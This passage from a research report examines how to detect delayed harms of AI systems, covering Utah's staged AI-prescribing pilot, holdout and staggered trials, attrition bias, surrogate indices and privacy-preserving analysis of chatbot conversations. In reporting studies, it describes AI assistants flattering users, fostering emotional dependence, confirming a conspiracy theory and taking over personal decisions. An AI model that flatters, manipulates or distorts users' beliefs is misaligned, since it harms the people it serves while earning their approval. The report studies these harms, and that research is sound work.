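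Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, the app issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews all of them afterwards. In the third, a physician checks only a sample. Accounts differ on the number of patients and the frequency of review. HealthDay reports that the second stage covers the next 400 patients, with weekly reviews, and that physicians will then check at least 10% of prescriptions once a month. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports 500 patients with daily reviews, followed by a weekly sample.

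*Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, summarises the company's agreement with the state. Under the agreement, the app can advance only if physicians agree with at least 95% of its prescriptions and it misses no "hard stops", meaning patients who must not have the drug.

The condition on agreement is fairly demanding. If physicians' true agreement rate were 90%, the app would have only about a 6% chance of reaching 95 out of 100. The company also tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

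The early stages provide much weaker evidence about rare harm to patients. By the rule of three, if none of the first 100 patients has a particular reaction, the true rate could be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without a case, it could be as high as 0.6%. If 100,000 people later used the app, a 0.6% rate would mean 600 reactions.

The rule on hard stops is less strict than it sounds because it applies only to patients who have a reason to be refused. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* lists pregnancy and a weakened immune system among the exclusions. Suppose ten of the first 100 patients have such a condition and the app catches all ten. It could still miss up to 26% of patients like these overall, because an app with that miss rate would have about a 5% chance of catching ten in a row (0.74¹⁰).

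Sampling slows detection further. Physicians have to check about 3,000 prescriptions to have a 95% chance of seeing a mistake that occurs once in 1,000. If they check one in ten, the app will have issued 30,000 by then, including about 30 with the mistake.

This design is reasonable for the most likely harms of an acne cream, which are redness, dryness and peeling. They appear soon after treatment starts, patients have weekly check-ins, and the company must report adverse events to the state within 24 hours. The design would work less well for a delayed harm, because the stages are defined by the number of patients rather than by time. If 500 people enrol by December, the app could reach its least supervised stage before anyone had used a treatment for more than three months.

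The reviewers could also miss a population-scale harm. If any of the eight medicines is an antibiotic, prescribing it more widely could increase antibiotic resistance, even though a physician would approve each prescription.

In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy asks companies in such pilots to report publicly every quarter how often physicians disagree with the AI, and to compare that with how often physicians disagree with each other. In an earlier Utah pilot, the company Doctronic used AI to renew existing prescriptions. Physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended in the first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Whether 91% is good depends on how often a second physician would have agreed with the first.

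### Two weeks and six months

The timeline below follows a new assistant from the start of its A/B test. It assumes the developer replaces the model after about ten weeks, based on OpenAI's five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly a year. The last two columns describe people who received the model on the first day and kept using the assistant, on the assumption that the next model affects them in the same way.

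| Day | What the developer does | A harm that takes a month to reach half its final size | A harm that begins after three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives the model to 1% of users | None | None |
| 14 | Ends the test and approves the release | 28% of the final effect | None |
| 21 | Gives the model to everyone | 38% | None |
| 75 | Replaces it with the next model | 82% | None |
| 180 | Tests a later model | 98% | Present |

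The one-month figure comes from research on social media by Sigerson and colleagues, who report that changes in how a platform ranks content affect the number of daily users at about that speed. If the developer measured the right outcome, a very large A/B test could detect such a harm on day 14, but would underestimate it by nearly three-quarters. The test could not detect the later harm, however many users it included.

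After day 21, everyone has the new model, so the developer has no comparison group. If users are lonelier on day 180, the developer cannot tell whether the assistant, the winter or something else caused it.

Early results often predict later ones. Sigerson and colleagues cite 200 A/B tests at Netflix in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Effects do still change in size. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) describes a seven-week experiment with 1.3 million users of WeChat Search, in which the effect of a new shortcut rose sharply for two weeks and then levelled off slightly lower. But experts at the workshop agreed that an effect seldom changes from good to bad.

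Reversals are exceptions, but Sigerson and colleagues report that they are more common when a platform changes the quality of its content. Facebook removed some quality checks, including one against clickbait, from the feeds of a randomly chosen group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, and after two years they were less active. Flattery may resemble clickbait in pleasing people at first. In the steering experiment, the appeal of warm models fell over four weeks.

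These results also all concern how much people use a product, which is easier to predict from early data than a harm that has not yet begun. An assistant could keep its users for years while making some of them worse off.

### Holdout groups

A developer can preserve a comparison by keeping a holdout group of users off a new system for a long period while everyone else gets it. LinkedIn sometimes holds back about 5% of users for over a month to check that an early effect lasts. By 2022, Meta had kept ads out of millions of Facebook users' feeds for more than nine years, according to Kellogg Insight's *Everyone hates ads on social media or do they*.

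Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that platforms keep holdout groups to measure the combined longer-term effect of many changes. Spotify's *What is a Holdout Group?* reports that changes that each looked good in an experiment sometimes had a negative effect as they accumulated over months. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for a fault in GPT-4o, but that fault was obvious within days. A holdout group could reveal a combined fault that takes longer to appear.

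Withholding the new model from 5% of users would not prevent the harm, because the other 95% would have it in the meantime. The developer could instead let 5% use the model for six months before anyone else. That would protect most people but delay the release by six months, and the developer might have a better model by then.

Rival products also weaken the comparison, because people whom OpenAI keeps on an old model can use Gemini or Claude instead. If 40% of the holdout group switch to a rival with the same effect as the new model, the measured difference falls to 60% of the true one. The number of people needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so the developer needs 2.8 times as many (1/0.6²). That is feasible for a company with a billion users but may not be for a trial with a few thousand volunteers.

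If the old model, which the holdout group keeps using, makes people just as dependent as the new one, the comparison will show no difference in dependence. To measure the effect of having an assistant at all, some people would have to go without one, and the developer cannot stop them from using another company's.

If a developer updates its model every ten weeks, a six-month holdout compares the old model with a series of two or three new ones. It can show that the series did harm, but not which model was responsible. The developer could get round this by randomising a trait instead of a version. For example, it could keep one group's assistant less warm than everyone else's through each update, and so learn about the effects of warmth even though no single model was in use long enough to study them.

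Withholding a product can be hard to justify. If the new model gives safer medical advice, the holdout group goes without it, and the case for ending the experiment gets stronger as evidence of the benefit grows. A developer can reduce this problem by giving everyone urgent safety fixes and withholding only the change under study. The Facebook experiment had the opposite problem, since its randomly chosen users had weaker protection against clickbait for two years.

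A long holdout is useful only if someone has decided what to measure. Xu and colleagues report that most of LinkedIn's long holdouts ended without anyone learning from them, and they recommend long holdouts only where the aim is clear. To study dependence, a developer would have to plan surveys before the holdout began, because activity logs alone would not be enough.

### Randomising schools, firms or regions

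A holdout group cannot reveal harm that affects users and non-users alike. If so many people use an assistant that the local chess club closes, members in the holdout group lose it too. To capture such effects, researchers can randomly assign whole groups, such as schools, firms or regions. Everyone in one school gets the assistant and nobody in another does, so the comparison includes the effects pupils have on each other.

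Researchers can also vary the share of residents who get access to an assistant. For example, they could give access to nobody in some towns, half the residents in others, and everyone in the rest. If residents without access in the half-access towns become lonelier than people in the no-access towns, the assistant has harmed people who never used it.

The main drawback of assigning whole groups is a loss of statistical power, because people in the same group resemble each other. The formula used for correlated opinions also gives the size of this loss. With 500 pupils per school and a correlation of 0.05 between the outcomes of any two pupils in the same school, each school provides as much information as about 19 individually assigned pupils. A trial with 40 schools and 20,000 pupils is therefore equivalent to one with about 770 individually assigned pupils, enough to detect an effect of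 0.2 standard deviations. Doubling the number of pupils per school would still leave each school equivalent to fewer than 20. To detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, researchers would need about 660 schools.

Larger groups keep more of the interference within each group, but there are fewer of them to compare. A country may have thousands of schools but only a dozen regions. With so few regions, a factory closing in one could distort the whole result.

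The groups also have to stay separate. A school can remove an assistant from its computers, but pupils can still use a rival on their phones. Use is easier to control in firms during working hours, but employees may use the same chatbot at home. Randomisation by group therefore works better for tools that an institution buys and manages than for assistants that anyone can download.

### Staggered introduction

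If every group will eventually get the system, researchers can randomise when each one gets it. For example, they could divide 24 regions at random into four sets of six, with the first set receiving an assistant at the start of the year and the others after three, six and nine months. Just before the third set starts, six regions have had the assistant for six months and twelve do not have it yet. Researchers can compare these two groups at the same moment, so a recession or a hard winter that affects all the regions alike does not distort the result.

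A staged rollout is easier to justify than permanently denying some regions the assistant, particularly if the developer could not supply everyone at once. The order has to be random, however, because the regions most eager to go first may differ from the others in ways that also affect the outcome.

The comparison ends when the last regions get access. In this example, researchers can compare use with no use for at most nine months, and by then they have only six regions on each side. A harm that begins in the second year would appear in all 24 regions, with no region without access to compare them with, although the regions that started first might show it sooner.

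Frequent updates also make it harder to compare regions. The last regions to start may receive a model three versions newer than the one the first regions began with. If people in the first regions are worse off, it may be because they have used the assistant for longer or because they started with a worse model. Keeping the model fixed for the year would solve this, but few developers would want to sell one that was nine months out of date.

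### Conditions based on long-term outcomes

Companies can run long experiments if they want to. Sigerson and colleagues found that at least seven platforms, including Google, Facebook, Pinterest and Airbnb, had tested a single feature for three months or more. These experiments tested advertisements, notifications and prices, and mostly measured commercial outcomes. Sigerson and colleagues think that chatbot developers may also find it difficult to judge long-term effects from short tests.

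After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI acknowledged that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when collecting and using feedback. This goes further than counting thumbs-up ratings on single replies, but a user can be satisfied with an assistant for years and also be dependent on it. OpenAI also did not promise to make any release conditional on how users were doing months later.

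Utah's rules come closer to such a condition. By the end of a pilot's eleventh month, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires a report on its safety and its benefits to public health, such as fewer emergency visits. A company that wants an extension must make its case in the same report. The state could therefore refuse to renew Nolla's pilot because of a harm that took most of a year to appear. But only patients who joined in the first five months will have six months of use to report by then. The report also does not have to include a comparison group. Acne can clear up or flare by itself, so without similar patients who saw a doctor, the state would struggle to tell how much of any change came from the app.

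## Studies that follow users over time

A longitudinal study can detect slow harms that a staged rollout misses because researchers measure the same people two or more times. For example, they might ask the same questions about loneliness in January, April and October. Whether researchers can use the answers to identify an effect of the AI depends mostly on why some people used it and others did not.

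### What each design can establish

A randomised trial with repeated measurement provides the strongest evidence. Researchers can compare the two groups at each measurement to see whether an effect grows, fades or begins late. With only one measurement, after six months, they could not distinguish a harm that was still growing from one that had peaked in the second week.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports on 7,200 students over three semesters. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start using AI at once or one term later, and measured learning by exams within each course. The trial provides good evidence about a single term, but little about whether the gains persist when an instructor repeats the course, because few classes used AI a second or third time.

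Chalkbeat's *AI can help students learn new material, but many aren’t using it* describes a two-year trial in Tennessee. Researchers randomly assigned low-performing students from 18 middle schools to use Khan Academy, a website with lessons and practice problems, during the school day. By the second year, these students were making faster progress in maths than a comparison group. The researchers do not credit the site's AI tutor, Khanmigo, for this progress, because students used it on only about a third of the days they spent on the site, often to send off-topic messages or demand the answer.

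In a panel survey, such as the year-long survey of Character.AI users, researchers follow people who use AI as much or as little as they like. This can establish how individuals change and which change came first, but not what caused the changes.

A withdrawal study asks users to stop using AI. If researchers choose at random who stops, as in the trial in which people gave up AI for two weeks or one day, they can estimate the effect of stopping. That effect is not always the reverse of the effect of starting. Someone who stopped seeing friends because of an assistant may start seeing them again, but someone who lost a skill may not regain it, and the study would then miss the harm. A dependent user may also feel worse at first, which would make the assistant look beneficial. Repeated measurement helps because distress that disappears by the sixth week is more likely to be a symptom of withdrawal,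 while distress that lasts suggests the assistant was meeting a real need. People who agree to stop may also be less dependent than those who refuse.

### Launches, bans and outages

Sometimes a whole population gains or loses access to a system on a known date. Researchers can then use an interrupted time series, which compares the outcome after that date with a continuation of its earlier trend. Let T be the date of the change, and let Dₜ be 0 before it and 1 afterwards. The outcome at time t is

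Yₜ = a + bt + cDₜ + d(t − T)Dₜ + eₜ.

The outcome is the sum of its starting level (a), the pre-existing trend (b per week), a jump at the change (c), any additional trend since then (d per week), and random variation (eₜ). The estimated effect at time t is c + d(t − T).

Suppose that a student helpline starts with 100 calls a week and the number rises by 0.5 each week. In week 40, the university gives every student an AI companion. On the old trend, the helpline would receive 130 calls in week 60, but it receives 145. If calls jumped by 5 at the launch and then rose by an extra 0.5 a week (the change in slope), the effect in week 60 is 5 + 0.5 × 20, or 15 calls. A delayed harm would appear mainly in the change in slope. For the use of 42 as a random seed in Kaggle programs, that change was about 0.9 percentage points a month after ChatGPT's release.

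The main weakness is that other things change at the same time. If exams also start in week 40, the students' exam stress will look like an effect of the companion. The trend may also have been about to change anyway, and because people take up a new system gradually, its effect has no clear start date. Researchers can reduce these problems by subtracting the change in a similar place where the system wasn't launched. This method, called difference-in-differences, works if the two places would otherwise have followed the same trend.

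Comparing only two points in time is weaker because it shows no earlier trend. *Integrating AI Tutors in a Programming Course* (2024) compares students who took a course in 2023 with those who took it in 2024, when it included AI tutors. Final exam grades did not differ significantly. The tutors may have made no difference, or they may have helped a group of students who were weaker to begin with. The 2023 students also already had access to ChatGPT.

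Outages are sudden, so few other causes are likely to coincide with them. Researchers can use them to study dependence by comparing how people feel with and without the assistant. But they cannot learn from an outage of a few hours how months of use have affected someone's friendships. A ban lasts longer, although many users will switch to a rival or find a way around it.

### An AI tutor over one term

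The University of Maryland was considering an AI study assistant for all 40,000 of its students, and its provost asked for a trial first. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, released by Liu, Sweet and colleagues in October 2026, reports the results. The researchers grouped 30 instructors who taught identical or similar courses and randomly assigned half to add the assistant to their course websites in autumn 2025. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and drew on materials the instructor selected. The trial included 2,379 students.

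Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with access than without it. The Romanian technology site Playtech, in *AI la facultate*, reports this as 4.12 points out of 100, based on 1,353 students. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations (2.88 points) lower, but this difference was not significant at the 5% level. In the same-course comparison, recorded participation in online activities such as discussions and quizzes was 0.90 standard deviations lower with access. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large among students who were the first in their family to attend university.

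About 74% of requests to the assistant were for information, explanations or solutions, and a grader reviewing each session on its own could reasonably have passed every correct answer. A loss of learning would appear only at the end of the term, in what students could do and which activities they had skipped.

The result is hard to explain, however, because only 14.6% of students with access ever used the assistant, and 40% of those used it in just one session. If access could lower grades only through use, these students would have to account for the whole 2.88-point difference, which means they lost an average of about 20 points out of 100 (2.88 / 0.146). Bartanen (2026) argues in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that one could reasonably dismiss the findings for this reason.

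In Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026), the provost, Jennifer King Rice, suggests that access to the assistant may also have signalled to students that AI was acceptable, which prompted them to use other AI tools. If so, the assistant's own records would contain almost no evidence of the harm.

Chance differences between instructors could also explain the result, because students of the same instructor share the same teaching and marking. If differences between instructors accounted for a tenth of the variation in grades, the trial would be equivalent to one that assigned about 270 students individually, and could reliably detect only effects above about 0.34 standard deviations. Comparing sections of the same course removes some of this variation but leaves fewer instructors. The trial is therefore fair evidence that merely offering this assistant did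 not help, and weaker evidence that it did harm.

Li and colleagues found the opposite in their trial, where AI raised scores on supervised, AI-free exams by 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). Their instructors designed their own tools, and most required students to attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before receiving an answer. At Maryland, only two instructors had the assistant set to guide students towards an answer instead of supplying it at the end of the term. This difference in setup is a plausible explanation for the opposite results, but it may not be the whole explanation, because the trials also differed in their courses and outcomes. Testing the underlying model before release could not have shown how instructors would set it up.

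### People who leave the study

Attrition, the loss of participants before a study ends, biases an estimate if the people who leave differ from those who stay. Suppose researchers randomly give a companion chatbot to 1,000 people and nothing to another 1,000, then count how many in each group are severely lonely a year later. If heavy users in the companion group suffer most and are least likely to return, the study will undercount severe loneliness in that group.

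| Companion group | Light users | Heavy users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the study | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Are severely lonely after a year | 40 | 100 | 140 (14%) |
| Return for the final survey | 640 | 60 | 700 |
| Return and are severely lonely | 32 | 30 | 62 (8.9%) |

In the control group, 5% are severely lonely, and 800 people return, with loneliness having no effect on who returns. The companion has therefore raised severe loneliness by 9 percentage points (14 minus 5), but the measured rise among people who return is only 3.9 points.

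One form of selection correction gives more weight to people who returned from groups that often drop out. Only 30% of heavy users returned, so each one who did counts as 1/0.3, or about 3.3 people. Among light users, 80% returned, so each counts as 1/0.8, or 1.25 people. The people who returned included 30 severely lonely heavy users and 32 severely lonely light users, so the corrected total is 30/0.3 + 32/0.8, which equals 140, the true figure.

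The correction works here because, among heavy users, lonely people were as likely to return as others. If the loneliest had left first, so that only 15 of the 60 returning heavy users were severely lonely, the corrected total would be 90 and the estimated effect would be 4 points instead of 9. The researchers could not detect this error from the data, because they never learn how the missing people felt.

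Researchers who don't want to rely on this assumption can calculate bounds on the effect. In the original example, 300 people are missing from the companion group. The share of the group that is severely lonely is 6.2% if none of the missing people are, and 36.2% if all of them are. The same calculation for the control group gives 4% to 24%. The effect could therefore be anything from a fall of 17.8 percentage points to a rise of 32.2.

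Narrower bounds require another assumption, such as that the companion never made anyone return who would otherwise have left. Under that assumption, the control group contains 100 extra returners, since 800 people returned in that group and 700 in the companion group. Researchers calculate the effect twice, once without the 100 loneliest returners in the control group and once without the 100 least lonely. This gives a rise of between 3.1 and 8.9 points. The result applies only to people who would have returned with or without the companion, so it leaves out those who left because of it.

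Researchers can lose fewer participants by collecting a second form of contact, which could have helped the year-long companion survey reach people who had left the platform. Official records can also cover people who ignore surveys. Li and colleagues used exam scores to measure learning, but only 2,019 of the 4,898 students they invited answered their survey. Among those who answered, 16 times as many said the AI had improved their experience as said it had made it worse. That comparison may leave out students who had no strong feelings or had lost interest in the course.

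### Who chooses to use AI

Lonely people may seek out AI companions, and motivated students may do extra practice, so differences between users and non-users may not be caused by the AI. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) contrasts the Maryland trial with another study by its lead author, Jing Liu. That study followed 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona who had access to a maths website with an AI tutor. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who used the site less or not at all, but the regular users may have been keener on maths from the start. Accelerate, the organisation that commissioned the study, hopes to fund a randomised trial to settle the question.

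A panel survey can remove part of this problem by comparing people with themselves. If αᵢ is a person's usual level of loneliness and Uᵢₜ is how much they use a companion in month t, their loneliness that month is

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + βUᵢₜ + eᵢₜ.

Subtracting each person's average from both sides removes αᵢ, so someone who has always been lonely no longer distorts the estimate of β, the effect of use. But it does not remove causes that change over time. If someone's partner leaves in March, they may become lonelier and also start talking to a chatbot, and the estimate of β will then include loneliness caused by the breakup. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026), in *The User-In-Context Framework*, suggest that a recent rejection may also affect how far people treat a chatbot as human.

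Researchers can deal with such causes by randomising encouragement instead of use. Suppose a random invitation raises the share of people who use a companion from 20% to 50%, and the invited group ends up 0.6 points lonelier on average. Dividing 0.6 by the 0.3 increase in use gives an effect of 2 points for each person who used the companion because of the invitation. The estimate is valid only if the invitation affects loneliness through use alone. The same calculation produced the implausible 20-point loss at Maryland, where giving a class access may have changed much more than whether students opened the assistant.

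### When the model is replaced

The Maryland results appeared about a year after the trial began, and OpenAI has since retired the model the assistant used. A product can also change during a study. Fabes and colleagues point out that a chatbot with a memory adapts to its user, so by the 500th conversation the user is responding to a different chatbot than in the tenth. The company may also update the model without telling anyone. Researchers should therefore record which version each participant used each day and whether its memory was on.

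Findings about people are more likely than findings about a product to apply to a successor model. If students learn less when they receive answers without attempting the problem, that will probably remain true with a better model, though the size of the loss may change because the new model may give answers more readily or make fewer mistakes. People's responses may not change steadily as a trait such as warmth increases. In the steering experiment, attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, so a model outside the tested range could have an unexpected effect. Researchers can also learn little from existing results about a new feature, such as speech in a model that previously used only text.

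A trial can also add new models while it runs. *StudentBench* (2026) compares AI tutors with human tutors and with no tutoring for the GRE, an entrance exam for postgraduate study. New AI tutors entered the trial as they became available, and the researchers randomly assigned students to one of the available AI tutors without telling them which model they had. With this design, researchers do not have to restart the trial for each release, but they still have to wait just as long for a long-term result.

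Changes to the product around a model can matter as much as changes to the model itself. Chalkbeat reports that after the Tennessee trial, Khan Academy redesigned its site to encourage more students to use Khanmigo. The trial's finding of low use may therefore be out of date, but it is still a useful warning about any AI tutor that students have to seek out themselves.

### Control groups that already use AI

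Control groups without AI are increasingly difficult to find. In a trial reported in The Hechinger Report's *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, researchers randomly assigned 193 teachers in Turkey to receive an AI teaching assistant or to continue as usual. Students whose teachers received the assistant found their classes less enjoyable and less interesting. The other teachers were free to use any AI tool they liked, so the trial compared a customised assistant with whatever teachers chose for themselves.

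If a share p₁ of the treatment group and a share p₀ of the control group use AI, and all AI tools have the same effect, the measured difference is

(p₁ − p₀) × the effect of using AI.

If 95% of one group and 75% of the other use AI, the expected difference in outcomes between the groups is only a fifth of the full effect, so the trial would need 25 times as many people as one that compared use with no use. Finding no difference might mean that AI is harmless or that it harmed both groups almost equally.

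A control group that uses other AI tools is less of a problem for a company that wants to know whether its new assistant is worse than the alternatives, because people without the assistant would use those alternatives anyway. Withdrawal studies, in which all participants start with AI and half give it up, are more useful for measuring the effect of AI as a whole. Researchers still have to check that those participants stop using it, preferably from records of use and not only from what participants report.

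### Predicting a late outcome from early ones

A doctor may use the size of a tumour as a surrogate outcome to predict survival, and a developer might want to use the first month's results to predict dependence after a year. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measures into one prediction. Let S be the early measures, X what researchers know about each person beforehand, and Y the late outcome. The method has three steps:

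1. In data on people whom researchers have already followed for long enough, estimate the average late outcome for each combination of early measures and prior characteristics: μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]. This is the surrogate index.
2. In a new randomised trial, measure S and X and calculate the index for every participant.
3. Subtract the control group's average index from the treatment group's. The difference is the predicted effect on Y.

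In the simplest case, this means multiplying the effect on each early measure by that measure's weight in the prediction and adding the results.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training experiment in four parts of California. They set aside the long-term results from Riverside and the records of who had received training in the other three places. Using only the first six quarters of data from Riverside, they estimated the programme's effect on employment over nine years. Their estimate was close to the measured effect, and its standard error was 35% smaller.

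The method depends on three assumptions. Assignment in the trial must be random, or as good as random once researchers account for prior characteristics. The treatment must affect the late outcome only through the early measures (surrogacy). The early measures must predict late outcomes in the same way in the old data and the new trial (comparability). Researchers cannot check surrogacy if no dataset includes both the treatment and the late outcome. Comparability is doubtful when the old data come from people who used a different model.

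Surrogacy fails if a new assistant affects later dependence in a way that early liking doesn't capture. Suppose that users of earlier assistants who liked the assistant less after a month had usually lost interest, and that each point lower in liking went with 0.5 points less distress at losing the assistant a year later. A new assistant lowers liking by 4 points compared with the old one, so the index predicts 2 points less distress, and the developer expects an improvement. But the new assistant also makes people feel responsible for it, which adds 5 points of distress without affecting how much they like it. Distress therefore rises by 3 points (−2 + 5).

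Adding an early measure of wanting, such as sadness when each week's conversations end, could fix this index if that sadness predicted later distress. This measure would not help with a harm that has no early signs, such as one that begins only in the fourth month.

The Hechinger Report's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* (2024) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students with ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without it, but scored 17% worse on a later test. An index based on earlier students, who usually learned more when they solved more problems, would have predicted higher test scores. Students with a version of ChatGPT that gave hints solved 127% more practice problems correctly, but did no better or worse on the test than students without ChatGPT.

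Satisfaction would be no better as a surrogate. CBS News' *Students who used AI were happier in class, UMass study finds* describes a comparison of two economics classes in which students encouraged to use AI were more satisfied than those banned from using it, but their grades were no different. In the trial by Li and colleagues, exam scores rose without any detectable change in satisfaction.

An index can also be wrong even if the early measures capture everything the treatment does. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that a hidden cause may affect both the early and the late outcome. For example, people with more free time may use an assistant heavily in the first week and still use it a year later. The index would then overestimate how much an early rise in use causes later use. Sigerson and colleagues cite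 a 21-month experiment with advertising on the music service Pandora, in which predictions from non-experimental data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

Surrogates learned from earlier long experiments are more reliable, because random assignment removes such hidden causes. Athey and colleagues recommend building a library that records which early measures have correctly predicted late outcomes in many studies. A library for chat assistants would have to start with trials that measure dependence, belief and social life for a year or more. Sigerson and colleagues note that few platforms have enough long experiments even for their own commercial measures, and conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long experiment for finding or checking surrogates.

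## Monitoring conversations inside the company

Long studies follow a few thousand people who agreed to take part, but a developer already holds the conversations of everyone who uses its assistant. It can search them for signs of harms too rare for any trial to detect. The main difficulties are that automated searches make mistakes and that a conversation contains only what someone chose to type.

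### How to study conversations without reading them

Users tell assistants about illnesses, debts and affairs, so companies look for ways to learn from conversations without letting staff read them. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses a tool that *Clio* (2024) introduced and that the company has since renamed Anthropic Insights. A typical study has six steps:

1. Sampling. The company draws a random sample of conversations from a fixed period.
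2. Screening. A small, cheap model discards conversations with no bearing on the question, such as most requests for computer code.
3. Classification. A stronger model reads each remaining conversation and answers fixed questions about it, for example whether the user seems unable to cope without the assistant.
4. Aggregation. Software counts the answers. If a question is open-ended, the model writes a short description without names, and the software groups similar descriptions.
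5. Privacy thresholds. The software drops any group with too few users or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information might leak from such summaries, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example. Another model then grades each summary for personal details.
6. Human checks. Staff read the summaries. They can also compare the classifier's answers with their own on conversations that users have given them permission to read.

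Privacy makes mistakes hard to find because nobody can look up the conversation behind a strange result. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of asking the model for each user's attitude to running. The model might label someone as disliking running because they asked for book recommendations. Similarly, asking what went wrong in each conversation will produce a fault every time. Anthropic therefore advises researchers to allow the answer "nothing notable" and not to measure how common a harm is by the size of open-ended groups.

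### Emotional use of ChatGPT

OpenAI and MIT ran the first large study of this kind on emotional attachment. According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI had never studied its users' attachment to ChatGPT before. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports about 36 million automated judgements on more than 3 million conversations, with no human review. The study used 25 classifiers, each a written question to a language model, such as whether the assistant uses a pet name or whether the user is distressed when the chatbot is unavailable.

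The study compared randomly chosen users of ChatGPT's voice feature with "power users", who had ranked among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Most of the roughly 6,000 power users in the main analysis almost never triggered most classifiers. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations.

OpenAI also received 4,076 replies to a short survey, but could compare answers with classifier results for only about 400 people. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often. This suggests that the classifiers detect something users recognise in themselves, but it does not establish that these people were worse off.

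Phang and colleagues fitted a line to each user's daily share of conversations that triggered a classifier. Over periods of up to three months, the trend was flat or falling for most users and rising for a small group. The researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or events in people's lives had caused the increases. Some of the decreases may be a return to normal, because people entered the study on a day of exceptionally heavy use.

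Logs can also suggest a cause that a trial does not confirm. In an earlier sample, most classifiers flagged spoken conversations 3 to 10 times as often as typed ones. But in the joint randomised trial with Fang and colleagues, people assigned to voice did not clearly show more emotional behaviour. The difference in the logs probably arose because people who want emotional contact choose voice.

### OpenAI's published rates

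OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for ChatGPT users in a given week. The last column applies these estimates to the 800 million weekly users OpenAI had that October.

| Possible sign in a user's messages | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
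| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. The rates also do not measure harm caused by ChatGPT, since many people would have been suicidal or psychotic without it. OpenAI warned that the estimates could change materially as its methods improved and that later figures might not be comparable. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published four months later, gives no new rates.

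In October 2026 OpenAI released its first figures on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. Teenagers used it for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2% talked to it for more than three hours without a break, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δημοσιοποιεί στοιχεία χρήσης του ChatGPT από εφήβους εν μέσω ανησυχιών* (2026) adds that over 80% of the teenagers in that small group had made at least one request related to learning. This is weak reassurance, because a teenager who made one such request could have spent most of the three hours on something else.

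Teenagers paused or stopped within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared. Without a similar group who saw no reminder, it is impossible to tell how many would have done so anyway.

### Conversations in which users may lose autonomy

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for cases where the assistant risked distorting a user's beliefs, making moral judgements for them, or taking over personal decisions such as what to write to a partner.

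About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers' classifier found signs that a distortion had occurred, as when a user adopted and acted on a conspiracy theory that Claude had confirmed. In 0.018%, it found signs that people had acted against their own values. Some had sent a message Claude wrote and then regretted sending it because it did not sound like them.

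Sharma and colleagues think the figures for actual distortion are probably too low, because people who act on bad advice may never return to mention it. But false alarms could make the figures too high. A rate of 0.048% is 720 conversations, and a classifier that wrongly flagged one in 2,000 harmless conversations would produce about 750 alone. When the researchers checked their classifiers against human ratings, over 95% of the classifiers' ratings were within one level of the human ones on a four-level scale. This agreement is good, but it does not rule out an error rate of one in 2,000.

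Users' ratings would have been a poor warning of harm. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three risks, and to those in which their beliefs seemed to have become distorted, but they rated conversations lower when they regretted what they had done.

These risks also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. The data don't show whether this happened because Claude became worse, because users became more willing to discuss personal problems, or because different people started leaving ratings.

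### The base-rate problem

When a condition is rare, even an accurate classifier is wrong about most of the people it flags. OpenAI makes this point about its own figures by comparing them to tests for rare diseases. Suppose that 0.1% of a million users are emotionally dependent, and a classifier has 90% sensitivity (the share of real cases it flags) and 99% specificity (the share of everyone else it does not flag). It would flag 900 of the 1,000 dependent users and 9,990 of the others, so only about 8% of the users it flagged would be dependent.

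| | Dependent | Not dependent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
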